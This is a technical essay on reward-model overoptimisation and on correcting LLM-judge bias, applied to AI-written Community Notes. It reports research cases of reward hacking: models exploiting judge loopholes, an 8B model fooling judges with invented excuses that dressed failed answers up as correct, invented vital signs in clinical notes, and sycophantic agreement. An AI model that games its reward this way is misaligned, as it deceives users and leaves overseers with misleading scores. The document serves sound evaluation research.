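Measuring how human judgement changes as optimisation gets stronger would take a great many labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, then used two methods to optimise a language model's answers against each proxy. Best-of-$n$ draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself.

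At first the gold score rose along with the proxy score. With further optimisation, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell.

The team measured the strength of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's. For each answer the optimised model gives, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier that answer has become. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, in units called nats, and it is 0 for an unchanged model. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

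$$R_{\text{best-of-n}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

$R$ is the gain in gold score over the original model. $\alpha$ represents the useful part of the optimisation, and $\beta$ represents how strongly the curve bends downwards. Both coefficients depend on which of the two methods is used and on the proxy. The second formula can't hold very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

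Setting the slope to zero gives the best stopping point. For best-of-n, this is $d = \alpha / 2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2 / 4\beta$. For reinforcement learning, it is $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gain is $\beta d$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at 1 point when $d = 2$ and falls to zero by $d = 4$.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they allowed more optimisation before the gold score fell. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Answers from a larger language model gained less from optimisation, but their gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

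These were models of the GPT-3 generation, but later work has found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extended the approach to include the amount of preference data, and its formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in its experiments. Both studies again used a model as the standard, GPT-4 in the first and a 70-billion-parameter reward model in the second.

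### How hard the note selectors push

The KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on the number of candidates, provided that no two have the same score. Let $u$ be the share of possible drafts that the chosen draft outscores. A single random draft is equally likely to have any $u$ between 0 and 1. Choosing the best of $n$ multiplies the probability of a given $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$, and averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen drafts gives

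$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For 3 candidates this is $1.10 - 0.67 = 0.43$ nats, and for 100 candidates it is $4.61 - 0.99 = 3.6$ nats.

X's Community Writer uses the learned rater ClaimOpinion to choose the best of up to three drafts from each writing model, so it applies at most 0.43 nats at that step. *Supernotes* (De, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated jury to rank 100 candidates, which applies about eight times as much. We can't tell from these figures whether either system has passed its peak, because the peak depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which nobody has estimated for notes.

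The figure of 0.43 nats also leaves out most of the selection in the Community Writer. Miller and colleagues also use ClaimOpinion as a filter, with a higher threshold for the larger feeds, and several other filters follow it. Keeping only a share $q$ of drafts adds $-\log q$ nats. In the largest feed, the system submitted notes on 11.7% of the posts it had drafted notes for, which adds 2.1 nats. If a single learned rater had made all these choices, the total would be at least 2.6 nats, as much as picking the best of 35 drafts.

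Several models select the drafts, and some of the filters reject a draft because of the post or the sources. The models and filters won't all overrate the same mistakes, so 2.6 nats is only a rough guide. But ClaimOpinion and the Helpfulness Rejector were both trained on past notes, so they may well overrate some of the same drafts.

The formula doesn't count the optimisation pressure from further training, because it compares the chosen draft only with other drafts by the same model. CN Grok, one of the two models that write drafts, has already had training based on what people found helpful, so even its average draft reflects that optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved a model much further in KL terms than best-of-n did. Miller and colleagues don't give a KL figure for CN Grok.

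The formula also leaves out some of the pressure in Supernotes. De and colleagues chose the prompt for writing candidates partly by the average score that the simulated jury gave to the results, so the jury had influenced all 100 candidates before it ranked them. But the formula overstates the pressure when candidates are nearly identical, because choosing among them changes little.

X forbids outside developers to use its data to train a foundation model, but they can also apply optimization pressure by using ClaimOpinion to choose the best of 90 versions of a note, which amounts to 3.5 nats.

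### Which mistakes training finds first

A learned rater can have many flaws that a language model never exploits. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if the model sometimes shows it and the learned rater rewards it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two conditions in a measure they call exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times a,$$

where $N$ is the number of answers the model writes in each training step, $p$ is the share of answers that show a certain worthless pattern, and $a$ is the share of those that the judge accepts. If a model writes 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of them and passes 60% of the time earns about 3 rewards per step. A pattern that passes 95% of the time but appears in only 0.3% of answers earns 0.7. The first pattern should take over sooner, even though the second is the judge's worse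 flaw.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems, where a hidden program could check the answers without relying on another model. They audited seven LLM judges for 14 known worthless patterns and carried out 36 training runs. The model learned to exploit the judge in 12 of those runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

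The more accurate of two closely related judges was also easier to exploit. It was right about 97.9% of the model's ordinary answers, compared with 93.3% for the other judge. But on hard problems, models trained against it learned to cheat in all three runs, compared with one of three for the other. Accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor measure of how a judge scores worthless patterns, because ordinary answers hardly ever contain them.

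The experiment doesn't show how common such hacking is. The small language model had produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 answers, so the researchers added examples to its training data to make the patterns more frequent. Models trained without these examples didn't learn this hacking within the 300 steps of a run.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts. The training method rewards an answer for scoring higher than other answers to the same problem. If honest answers rarely succeed, a worthless answer that the judge wrongly scores highly will outscore most of the others and get a large reward. Writing notes may be similarly hard, since only about one note in ten reaches Helpful status.

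A model can exploit a learned rater even when people wrote the target text. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models to critique two responses before choosing the better one. The models often chose the right response for bad reasons, so the team also rewarded critiques that resembled a person's critique of the same pair. Another language model measured the similarity.

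The team first considered recall, the share of the person's points that the critique covers. In a check on 49 critiques, recall had been the most accurate measure tested, at 94%. During training, however, the reward model learned to write too many criticisms, which raised its reward but lowered its benchmark results. If a person makes three points, a critique with three points that matches two of them has a recall of 67%. A critique with 20 points that matches all three has a recall of 100%, even though its other 17 points match none of the person's.

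Wang and colleagues then used F1, which would be only 26% in the second example because most of the critique's points have no match. But after long training, the reward model began repeating the same criticism, wrote critiques that were far too long, and chose the better response less often. In response, the team instructed the similarity-scoring model to check for repetition first.

### Reasoning judges

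LLM judges that reason at length before giving a score do better on standard tests than judges that answer at once. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether they are also safer to train against, using a set-up like Gao and colleagues'. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges from the Qwen3 family to reproduce its scores, then trained three language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

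By the end of training, nearly all the language models received almost the maximum score from the judge they had trained against, but the gold scores were very different. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold standard before this training, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Gold score of the models trained against it |
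|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14 billion parameters | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| The same, with scoring guides from the gold standard | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, had seen only the gold scores | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, had also seen the gold standard's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, had also seen the gold standard's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |

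A judge's agreement on ordinary responses did not reliably predict what happened when models were trained against it. The judge with the highest agreement produced models that ended badly, while one with nearly the lowest agreement produced models with excellent gold scores. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the decline but didn't prevent it.

The excellent gold scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues read 100 responses from one of the best-scoring models, which was based on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that all of them used the same strategy. Each response failed to do what the user had asked, gave an invented reason for this, and added text that presented the result as correct. The gold standard still gave them high scores. The researchers had already included warnings against manipulative responses in the gold standard's instructions, and adding more specific warnings didn't help.

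The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, a judge that had not been used in the experiment. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this model's responses to those of a Gemini model about 90% of the time, which placed this model above much stronger ones. On the harder general prompts it scored 39%, but a second model, trained against a judge that compared responses in pairs, scored 86%.

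Gao and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their models weren't capable enough to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formulas might fail once models could. The 2026 result suggests that a model doesn't need to be very capable to do this. After 700 to 1,000 steps of slow progress, a model with 8 billion parameters found by trial and error how to manipulate a much larger judge.

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold standard's reasoning is essential for training a good judge. Their results also fit a less favourable explanation, that a judge trained to imitate this reasoning also learns the gold standard's errors. A response that exploits the judge would then exploit the gold standard too. Judges trained only on the scores may have made different errors, which would explain why the gold standard detected when models exploited those judges.

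### What a model gold standard can hide

Suppose that a learned rater's score is the sum of people's judgement, an error it shares with the gold model and an error of its own, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If all three are independent and normally distributed around zero, people's judgement accounts for half of a high score on average, and the shared error for a quarter. A text that scores 4 with the learned rater would then get about 3 from the gold model and about 2 from people. Comparing the learned rater with the gold model would show an excess of 1 point, when the real excess is 2. If the shared error were the learned rater's only error, the comparison would show no excess, even though high scores would still exceed people's judgement on average.

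The gold-model experiments measure how far two models' scores diverge under optimisation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments leave out the gap between the labels and what people want, and that reward models may be too similar to one another for the results to carry over to real use. Language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so reward models are likely to share many errors too.

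The bias can go in either direction. A gold model may also give low scores to unusual texts that people would like, which would make the measured decline larger than the real one. But a falsely reassuring result is the more dangerous error. Liu and colleagues would have concluded from the gold scores and the benchmark alone that reasoning judges solve the problem, but they read the responses and found that the judges don't.

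### How well the remedies work

The easiest precaution is to test with a different judge from the one used in training. Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, did this for a model that answers questions about whole books. In early experiments, the model had often learned to exploit the judge that graded its answers. The team added a screen for evasive, ambiguous or overlong answers. They trained the model with a judge based on Qwen3-14B and measured its final accuracy with a much larger Qwen3 model. However, two models from the same family may share weaknesses.

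In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a separate judge detected the decline in models trained against judges without reasoning. But neither it nor a judge from another model family detected the manipulation by models trained against the best reasoning judges. A falling score from a separate judge is therefore good evidence of hacking, although a rising score is weak evidence that there is none.

Developers can also close each loophole as they find it, as Wang and colleagues did with repetition. Lyu and colleagues tested this approach by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one of the worthless patterns. A different pattern took over in all four runs. Lyu and colleagues had correctly predicted the new pattern in three of them, so an audit can at least suggest which loophole to close next.

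Another common remedy is to limit how far the model drifts, usually by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence from the original model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early. At any given distance from the original model, the gold score was no higher with the penalty than without it. They warn that the result may depend on the training settings. Liu and colleagues tried a penalty with judges that didn't reason, and it didn't prevent the decline.

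Stopping early helps if the developer knows when quality peaks. The learned rater's score can't be used to find that point, because it keeps rising. The developer has to measure quality by another standard during training, which again requires human labels.

In principle, the case for fresh human labels is strongest, because they can correct the learned rater on the texts the model has started to write. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit of dividing a training run into $k$ equal parts and training a new reward model before each. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the parts' distances add up to $d$, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, one run to $d = 4$ gains 1.2 points, while four runs of $d = 1$ gain 4. These gains are calculated from the formula, not measured in an experiment, and they assume that every new reward model is as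 good on the new texts as the first was on the old ones.

Wang and colleagues have some experimental evidence for updating a learned rater. People had written critiques for only part of their data, so the team trained an extra model to predict the similarity reward for the rest. The extra model's accuracy declined steadily during training if it stayed fixed, but remained high if the team kept updating it on the reward model's latest critiques. The updates required no new human work because the team compared the latest critiques with ones that people had already written. This saves labour where a person's answer can serve as a reference for many outputs, but a rating of one particular note can't be reused in this way.

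### Choosing which outputs people should label

Where human labels are scarce, the choice of outputs to label matters a great deal. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, start from an idealised description of training. If a model originally gives output $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$, training it against a judge's score $j(x)$ changes the probability to

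$$\pi_j(x) \propto \pi(x)\, e^{\eta j(x)},$$

where $\eta$ is the strength of the optimisation. Suppose 3% of a model's outputs are bad and the judge scores them 1 point above the good ones. With $\eta = 4$, their odds are multiplied by about 55, and they make up 63% of the outputs after training. But if the developer asks an expert to label 20 outputs before training, there is a 54% chance that none of the 20 is bad.

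The proposed remedy, envelope sampling, assumes that the expert's judgement lies within a certain distance of the judge's scores. For each possible output, the method finds the highest probability a model could give it after training against any scoring rule within that distance. It then draws outputs for labelling in proportion to these probabilities. In practice, the developer can train a trial model against the uncorrected judge, draw outputs from it and keep the rarer ones more often. Experts label these outputs, and the developer uses the labels to correct the judge, then trains the original model against the corrected judge.

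In the main experiment, a language model wrote clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations. The judge scored the notes for completeness, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs, such as a blood pressure nobody had mentioned. Another model revised the judge's scoring guide after seeing eight labelled notes. In one version these were typical notes by the original model, and in the other they came from envelope sampling.

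With typical notes, the share of notes containing at least three invented vital signs rose from 1.6% before training to 19.8% after it. With envelope sampling, it fell to 1.0%. A sample of eight typical notes would include such a note only about 12% of the time, so the labels probably contained little sign of the problem. Overall quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.651 to 0.563 with typical notes and was 0.658 with envelope sampling. Envelope sampling therefore prevented a serious loss of quality, but the notes were hardly better than before training.

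No physician took part in the experiment. GPT-5.6 Terra provided the eight labels and judged the final notes, and the related model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the scoring guide. If these models overlook the same faults in a note, the results won't show them. Invented vital signs are a fairly safe measure because a model can check the note against the conversation, but the overall quality scores are more doubtful.

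In a second experiment, a model answered trivia questions with known answers after the user had suggested a wrong one, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimisation and 37.7% after it. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on typical answers left the error rate above 33%, whereas 256 labels from envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%. This result is clean but idealised, because the researchers calculated the effect of training with the formula instead of training a model.

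Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption about the distance between the judge and the expert is usually impossible to verify, but the practical advice depends on it less. Labels are more useful on outputs that the judge's errors would make common after training than on a model's current outputs. In Community Notes, this would mean asking contributors to rate some of the drafts that ClaimOpinion scores highest, including unusual ones that other filters would remove.

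### Has anyone measured this for notes?

None of these studies measures proxy reward hacking of a note-helpfulness predictor. The nearest evidence is the follow-up test of Supernotes, in which people preferred the jury's pick to a random candidate 61.5% of the time. So choosing among 100 candidates still improved the notes on average, though choosing among fewer might have improved them more.

One measurement can't show whether the gain was still growing at 100 candidates or had already peaked, because the best-of-n formula can fit it either way. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the jury's pick led by 0.47 points, and 100 candidates correspond to $d = 1.90$. If $\beta$ is 0.05, $\alpha$ must be 0.34 to fit this result, and the gain would still be growing at 100 candidates. If $\beta$ is 0.26, $\alpha$ must be 0.74, and the gain would have peaked at 0.53 points with about 20 candidates, so adding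 the other 80 would have made the notes slightly worse.

To tell these cases apart, researchers could have the jury choose among 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 candidates for the same posts, then ask people to compare each pick with a random candidate. On X, the Community Writer could submit a random draft instead of ClaimOpinion's choice for a small share of posts. If contributors rated the random drafts as highly as the chosen ones, choosing with ClaimOpinion would not be improving ratings.

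## Checking a learned rater with a small set of human labels

If a learned rater scores every answer 0.2 points higher than people do, its scores correlate perfectly with theirs, but its average is 0.2 points too high. Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a constant difference between them doesn't affect it. A developer who wants to know what share of a model's answers people would accept therefore needs human labels to measure the error. A few hundred can be enough to correct the rater's average over many thousands of answers.

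A judge that agrees with people on 85% of texts can still get the average wrong. All its mistakes could be approvals of bad texts, which would make its approval rate 15 percentage points too high. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that the mistakes could also favour one model and penalise another. If the judge scored one model 15 points too high and the other 15 points too low, it could rank them wrongly. Its ranking is therefore certain to be correct only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points, and leading models often differ by only a few.

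A judge's ranking of models can even be exactly backwards. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge would, plus some the judge would get wrong. The judge marks those extra correct answers as mistakes, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

Collecting more scores from the same judge makes the estimate more precise without moving it closer to the truth. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from raw judge scores in 50 trials, and none contained the true average. Their "true" scores came from GPT-5 instead of people, but the statistical problem is the same.

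### Correcting a yes-or-no judge

If a judge simply accepts or rejects each text, two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of good texts that it accepts, and specificity is the share of bad texts that it rejects, where "good" means that people would accept the text. The judge's observed acceptance rate combines correct and mistaken approvals:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{true rate} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true rate}) \times (1 - \text{specificity}).$$

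Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for LLM judges:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 accepts 60% of texts. The true share of good texts is $0.2 / 0.5$, or 40%. Out of 100 texts, the judge accepts 36 of the 40 good ones and 24 of the 60 bad ones. The error is larger when good texts are rare. If people would accept only 10% of texts, about the share of notes that become Helpful on X, this judge would accept 45%.

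The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad texts equally often. When J is small, any mistake in the error rates causes a larger mistake in the estimate. If the developer measures those rates on 100 good and 100 bad texts, the 95% interval around the 40% estimate is about ±12 points, even with unlimited judge scores. Asking people about 200 random texts and ignoring the judge would give ±7 points.

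Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better response. For every judge, human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate than the corrected one. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to be more precise. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both need to be above about 85% before the corrected estimate can be more precise.

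### Error rates depend on who wrote the text

The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates on the new texts as on the labelled ones. Suppose the developer measured the specificity of 0.6 on human-written notes, but bad model-written notes are more polished and the judge rejects only half of them. If it accepts 60% of the model-written notes, the true rate is $0.1 / 0.4$, or 25%, instead of the 40% the developer would report.

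Correcting a comparison with the wrong error rates can make it less accurate than leaving it uncorrected. Suppose people would accept 40% of both human-written and model-written notes. With the same specificities as before, the judge accepts 60% of the human-written notes and 66% of the model-written ones, a false advantage of 6 points for the model. Applying the error rates measured on human-written notes to both groups gives estimates of 40% and 52%, which doubles the false advantage to 12 points.

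Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case of this with biology questions that had known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it could hardly tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The judge's raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting them with the same error rates for both models widened the gap to 33.0 points. On mathematics questions, the two models were practically tied and the judge's J didn't differ significantly between them, but the same correction method still put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

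Medical researchers call such differences between groups spectrum effects. For example, Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, studied cervical smear tests from 1,781 women. The smear test's accuracy varied with the patient's age, the study setting and the result of a human papillomavirus test.

Editing a judge's prompt can also change its error rates. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" examples shown to the judge. Too many "yes" examples raised a model's measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark, while an equal excess of "no" examples didn't push that accuracy below the human consensus. The experiment used only one judge, but it is a good reason to measure error rates again after changing a prompt.

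Some developers try to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long answers, without measuring error rates. This can make the results worse if people also prefer the longer answers. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), removing the effect of length helped on a dataset where length was irrelevant to quality. On a second dataset, where GPT-4 supplied the reference rankings and also favoured longer answers, the judge identified 52% of the top two answers, down from 58%. Removing the effect of length also made the results worse on a third dataset, where length was strongly correlated with human scores.

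### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a more general correction, which also works for raters that give scores instead of a yes or no. The rater scores a large set of $N$ items, and people label a separate random sample of $n$ items. The average gap between the human labels $y$ and the rater's scores $f$ on the sample then corrects the average on the large set:

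$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde{x}_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j - f(x_j)\bigr).$$

If the rater averages 0.70 on 10,000 items, and on 400 labelled items people average 0.58 while the rater averages 0.68, the gap is −0.10. Adding that gap to 0.70 gives an estimate of 0.60.

The 95% confidence interval combines the uncertainty in the gap with the uncertainty in the rater's average:

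$$\hat{\theta} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{y-f}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}.$$

If the standard deviation is 0.4 for the gaps and 0.3 for the scores, the prediction-powered interval is 0.60 ± 0.04. The 400 human labels alone would give 0.58 ± 0.05 if their standard deviation is 0.5. Scoring a million more items would hardly narrow the prediction-powered interval, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 400 labels.

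The basic method can be less precise than human labels alone if the rater is poor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that weights the rater's scores by $\lambda$. In the example, the estimate becomes $0.58 + \lambda(0.70 - 0.68)$. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. With the right weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from human labels alone.

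Angelopoulos and colleagues don't assume that the rater is accurate, but their basic method requires the labelled and unlabelled items to be random samples from the same population. The rater also has to be independent of both samples. If a developer trains it on the 400 labelled items, it will fit those labels unusually well, and the measured gap will be too small. The samples must be large enough for their averages to approximately follow a bell curve, and the human labels have to represent the judgement that the developer wants to estimate.

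Lee and colleagues show that the two corrections stay accurate under different changes in the texts. If the share of good texts rises from 40% to 70%, the yes-or-no judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 accepts 75% of the texts. The correction based on error rates gives the right answer, 70%. Prediction-powered inference with the old gap of −20 points gives 55%, because the gap depends on the share of good texts. Neither correction is reliable if the judge's error rates also change, but new labels on the new texts fix both.

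In Fiedler's biology test, a weighted version of prediction-powered inference, using human labels for both models, correctly put Gemma ahead. But it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, with an interval from 5.9 to 23.7 that excluded the true lead of 4.8. So even the better method can give misleading results when the judge is this poor.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues worked out the greatest saving that any unbiased method of this kind can achieve when both the judge and people give yes-or-no verdicts. If $\rho$ is the correlation between their verdicts, judge scores can increase the effective number of human labels by at most a factor of

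$$\frac{1}{1 - \rho^2},$$

however many items the judge scores. A correlation of 0.5 makes 300 labels worth at most 400, and a correlation of 0.9 makes them worth about 1,580.

High correlations are hard to reach when the judge is no better than the model it evaluates. Dorner and colleagues prove that $\rho^2$ is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the correct verdict at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model answers correctly. The judge can then save at most half of the human labels. For example, if a model answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.9, the judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1.64. A developer who would otherwise need 1,000 labels still needs about 610.

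In the paper's experiments with yes-or-no judge scores on MMLU and MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants, the factor exceeded two only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit of two doesn't apply if judging is much easier than answering, or if the developer has trained a specialised judge that makes far fewer mistakes than the evaluated model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes could raise the factor to at most four.

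The limit also applies to predictors of Helpful status. About 90% of notes don't become Helpful, and swapping the names "Helpful" and "not Helpful" doesn't change the correlation. A yes-or-no predictor with at most 90% accuracy therefore can't save more than half of the human labels. Always predicting "not Helpful" would also be about 90% accurate, but it would save no labels.

Landesberg and Narayan report a much larger saving, with 99% accuracy in ranking pairs of model configurations at one fourteenth of the cost of having GPT-5 label everything. Dorner and colleagues, by contrast, compare methods that give equally precise estimates. Using GPT-5 alone to label a small random sample would also have been much cheaper than Landesberg and Narayan's baseline.

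### Can a judge replace an annotator?

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test of whether a judge is good enough to replace a human annotator. The test needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one annotator at a time and compares how well that person and the judge match the remaining annotators on each item. The judge wins if it does significantly better than the person after an allowance for its lower cost. It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the annotators, which means at least two when there are three.

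The test requires the same people to label all the items, which rarely happens on X because contributors choose what to rate. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items, takes several human labels for each, and replaces one label per item with the judge's. It then compares agreement within these mixed panels with agreement within the all-human panels. By default, disagreement may rise by at most 10%. For example, if the human panels have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.60, there must be enough data to rule out an alpha of 0.56 or lower for the mixed panels.

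Judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The number rose to 95 when each judge used its best prompting technique, but trying several techniques on the same items gives a poor judge more chances to pass by luck. The result depended mainly on the task, so passing on one task is weak evidence that a judge will pass on another.

A judge can pass these tests and still have the wrong average. Some annotators are lenient and others are strict, so much of their bias cancels out over a large sample, but if one judge supplies all the labels and is 5 points too lenient, the average will be 5 points too high. The tests also can't detect mistakes that the judge shares with people, such as approving a persuasive false note.

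Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass without matching the views of a smaller group, and suggest testing each group separately. For Community Notes, this would mean testing the judge separately against contributors on each side of the viewpoint scale, because a judge that matches only the larger side can't replace the bridging algorithm's mixed panel.

### When the human sample is flawed

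The corrections assume that the human labels are true, so a flaw in the sample can make a correct method produce a precise but wrong estimate. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* (Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf, 2023) reviews similar problems in medicine, where researchers check a new test against a more reliable one.

Incorporation bias arises when the people who make the reference diagnosis already know the new test's result. Labels made with a model's help have the same problem, which inflates measured agreement. Suppose that, in the prediction-powered inference example, annotators copied the rater's score on a random 40% of the 400 items. The average gap would shrink from −0.10 to −0.06, and the estimate would rise from 0.60 to 0.64. The gaps would also vary less, so the interval would narrow to ±0.03 and exclude the correct value.

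Some reference sets openly include model labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), people scored 15 of 54 code-quality cases, and a model calibrated on their scores labelled the other 39. The paper acknowledges that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model.

Letting the rater choose which drafts people label is another problem, because it produces selective labels. Medical researchers call this partial verification bias, and it makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. Suppose a rater with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 screens 1,000 drafts, of which 400 are good. It accepts 360 good drafts and 240 bad ones, and rejects 40 good and 360 bad. If people label all the accepted drafts but only a random tenth of the rejected ones, they will find 364 good drafts and 276 bad ones. Measured sensitivity will be 360/364, or 99%, and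 measured specificity 36/276, or 13%. With these values, the correction estimates that about −226% of the drafts are good, which is impossible.

This error is easy to fix if the developer knows each draft's chance of being selected for labelling. Counting every labelled rejected draft ten times gives the correct values, 0.9 and 0.6. But if people labelled no rejected drafts, measured sensitivity would be 1 and specificity 0, and no weighting could recover the true rates. Stahlmann and colleagues explain that leaving out inconclusive cases, such as undecided notes, can also inflate measured accuracy.

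A sample of human labels can also be out of date. Suppose a rater gives a language model's texts an average score of 0.70 and people give them 0.60, a gap of −0.10. Training the model against the rater then raises the rater's average to 0.80, while people's average stays at 0.60. Adding the old gap to the new score gives 0.70, which wrongly suggests that the texts have improved by 0.10. The gap is now −0.20, and measuring it requires human labels on the new texts.

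Developers have tried to reuse old labels by giving more weight to texts that resemble the new ones. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes this for retraining reward models as the language model changes. But weighting can't provide evidence about texts that were missing from the old sample. Using reweighted old answers, Landesberg and Narayan correctly ranked pairs of new model configurations by quality only 38% to 47% of the time, compared with 94% when a calibrated judge scored new answers. For the configurations that differed substantially from the old one, only 19% to 49% of the old answers were typical of the new output.

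### A sampling protocol

The simplest way to avoid selective labels is to choose drafts at random before any filter runs and have people label them regardless of score. If 10% of drafts are good, a sample of 400 will contain about 40 good ones, enough to measure a sensitivity of 0.9 to within about 9 percentage points. Including extra high-scoring drafts makes the estimate more precise, provided the analysis adjusts for each draft's chance of selection. Drafts chosen to find loopholes need the same adjustment, or the developer can leave them out of the estimate.

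Several people should label each item without seeing the learned rater's score or one another's answers. If possible, they shouldn't know whether a person or a model wrote the text. The developer also needs to be confident that the labelers aren't using a model to help them, which is easier with a small supervised panel than with anonymous crowd workers.

For each item, the developer should record:

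- the exact text, its date, and the post or prompt it responded to
- who or what wrote it, including the model version and any human edits
- which filters accepted or rejected it, and its chance of entering the sample
- who labelled it, and whether they saw any model output first
- the version and prompt of the learned rater that scored it

With these records, the developer can calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for human-written, model-written and jointly written texts. A small sample can't establish that the rates are the same. Detecting a fall in specificity from 0.6 to 0.5 with 80% probability takes about 385 bad texts from each source. Even if the measured rates don't differ significantly, it is therefore safer to correct each source with its own labels than to combine the sources.

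*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) offers a method for cases with too few labels to do this. The method keeps a judge's error rates within set bounds and can treat groups of texts separately. This makes the estimates more stable, but they would be wrong if the bounds were wrong.

Fiedler recommends reporting whether a result is raw or corrected, how many human labels it uses, and whether the models being compared share those labels. Reports should also give the judge's error rates and J with confidence intervals. If J is very low, the developer should make a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

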